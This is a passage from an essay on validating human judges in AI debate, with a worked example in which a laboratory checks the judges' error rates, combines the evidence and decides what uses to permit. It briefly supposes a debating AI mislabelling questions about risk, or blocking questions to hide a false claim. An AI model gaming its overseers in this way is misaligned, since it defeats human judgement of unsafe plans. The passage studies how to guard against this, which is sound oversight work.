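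Relying on only a few key papers would simplify the connections, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that the developer must then trust whoever chose the papers. They also think existing debate protocols can't properly combine correlated, uncertain sub-claims, so the laboratory can't just leave this task to its debaters.

### What a reason in advance adds

The probability that the assumption is true depends on both the ratio from the checks and how plausible the assumption was beforehand. If it was as likely to be true as false, a ratio of 4.9 to 1 makes it 83% likely to be true. If the odds were 4 to 1 in favour, the same ratio makes it 95% likely. If they were 9 to 1 against, it is still only 35% likely, and the laboratory should think it probably false even though it passed five checks.

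Knowing why judges make mistakes can justify better starting odds. If the laboratory has reason to think that most mistakes about control groups come from misreading long passages, it can limit each final question to a short passage and, before marking any answers, expect fewer mistakes. Knowing the cause can also reduce s. If misreading and a few familiar misconceptions account for nearly all mistakes, and the laboratory has tested for each separately, a false assumption has fewer ways to go undetected. Reducing s from 20% to 5% would raise the ratio after five passes from about 5 to about 19.

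Knowing the cause also helps the laboratory decide which untested questions its results cover. Anyone who can read a short passage accurately can tell whether it describes a waiting list, even in a plan that nobody has marked. But accurate reading is little help in judging whether a model that passes the safety test will behave well in use. A judge could read the whole test report correctly and still be wrong, because they don't know how such models behave.

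Explanations are easy to invent after a good result, and Cronbach and Meehl warn that "rationalization is not construct validation". The laboratory should write down the suspected cause before seeing the result and derive a prediction that could fail. If misreading is the cause, judges should make more mistakes when the passage is longer and the question is the same. If length makes no difference, the laboratory no longer has its reason for trusting answers about short passages.

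### The laboratory's argument about control groups

Suppose the laboratory has run its checks on final questions about control groups, using the panels of eleven that will judge during training. The table gives invented results with 95% confidence limits.

| Check | What it showed | What remains assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of opposite questions | 12 contradictions in 1,000 pairs, so at least 0.6% of answers were wrong | The judges are not consistently wrong |
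| Questions with known answers | 1 mistake in 236, so an error rate below 2% | The answer key is right, and the debaters' questions are no harder |
| Day-long reviews of questions from the final debates | 3 disagreements in 386, so disagreement below 2% | The statisticians err on at most 1% |
| Month-long reviews of 50 of those questions by epidemiologists | No answers changed, though as many as 6% might in a larger sample | The epidemiologists do not share the statisticians' misconceptions |
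| Ten tests during training | No test reached six mistakes | The judges did not get much worse between tests |
| A system trained to defend flawed plans | None of 500 arguments succeeded, so fewer than 0.6% of such arguments would | The main system has not found better arguments |
| Review of whole plans | None of 59 approved plans was unsound, so fewer than 5% are | The reviewers can find flaws that the debaters missed |
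| Simulated trials | No mistakes on 149 questions, so an error rate below 2% | Real pupils behave enough like the simulated ones |

The results do not establish the 2% bound. The day-long reviews put disagreement between the judges and the statisticians at no more than 2%, and the statisticians may be wrong on 1%, so the judges could be wrong on 3%. Even the 1% is a judgement about the statisticians' competence, because the epidemiologists' 50 reviews are too few to confirm it. The second row gives a limit of 2%, but for questions people ordinarily ask, not for those the debaters chose.

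The laboratory should therefore claim 3% and see whether it can still use the protocol. In the earlier example, raising the tolerance from 2% to 3% under Irving's overwriting rule reduced the share of sound plans that passed from 88% to 60%. The laboratory would lose more than a quarter of the sound plans it would have approved at 2%, but a false claim would be less likely to win.

Five of the eight checks depend on the statisticians' view of what is right: the known answers, the day-long reviews, the tests during training, the trained search and the reviews of whole plans. If they have the pass rates and the 20% blind spot from the example, together they favour the 3% figure by about 5 to 1. The simulated trials raise this to about 15 to 1, if whoever wrote the simulation did not build the same misconception into it. The epidemiologists' reviews are a reason to choose a smaller s. The check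 for contradictions can't count as a separate pass, because judges who share a misconception can be perfectly consistent.

### Deciding what to permit

Whether 15 to 1 is enough depends on what the laboratory could gain or lose. Using the system is worthwhile on average if the odds in favour of the assumption exceed the loss if it is false divided by the gain if it is true. Suppose the system saves the £4,000 cost of an expert review, and an unsound trial wastes £40,000. Suppose also, as a worst case, that every approved trial is wasted if the assumption is false. The odds must then exceed 10 to 1. If the laboratory starts from even odds, the five checks marked by statisticians are not enough to justify using the system, but adding the simulated trials is.

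The laboratory could **lower the stakes** instead. If it used the system only for small trials costing £16,000, it would need odds of 4 to 1, which the five checks provide. Approving fewer trials would limit the total loss before the next audit, which matters if the laboratory could not survive a large loss. It would not change the required odds, because it reduces the gain and the loss in the same proportion. Buhl and colleagues define a low-stakes setting similarly, by the most harm one decision can do and the number of decisions the system makes before its next round of training.

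All the laboratory's evidence comes from questions of a different kind from the one about the safety test. The laboratory also cannot limit the loss from an error, because a single wrong approval could release a model that does irreversible harm. Buhl and colleagues accept that their third and fourth claims both fail in settings where a few errors can be disastrous. The laboratory should therefore **withhold use**, meaning that it should not use any judge's verdict on this question to train the system or to decide whether to release a model. People can still investigate objections raised in the debates. Cronbach and Meehl similarly allow a test without enough evidence behind it to be used as a source of suggestions that other evidence must confirm.

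The laboratory should **narrow the domain** to exclude questions about acceptable risk. Buhl and colleagues exclude value judgements from their safety case, and the laboratory can leave these questions to an ethics committee. It would then use the system only for plans such as tutoring trials, where the other final questions concern matters the laboratory has tested. But someone has to classify the questions, and Alice would benefit from presenting a question about risk as one about control groups. The laboratory should have people check a random sample of the classifications and treat their accuracy as another assumption in the argument. Buhl and colleagues also suggest letting debaters block questions on which judges are likely to be biased, although a debater could misuse this to avoid a question that would expose a false claim.

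If the laboratory has a promising argument with one doubtful step, it should add a different kind of check before it widens use of the system. The fourth step is the obvious one to doubt, because reviewing only 59 plans means that as many as one approved plan in 20 could still be unsound. More reviews by the same team could reduce that figure only for flaws the team can recognise. Following some trials to completion, including a few that the system rejected, could reveal other flaws.

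The permission should state which kinds of plan and which version of the system it covers, the largest trial it allows, and the results that would end it. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, describes validity as a matter of degree that new findings can strengthen or overturn. If a completed trial reveals a flaw that the debaters, judges and statisticians all missed, the laboratory should stop approving similar plans while it investigates. The flaw is an actual case of the shared blind spot that the laboratory had given a 20% chance, so the laboratory can no longer count the five passes as 5 to 1 evidence.
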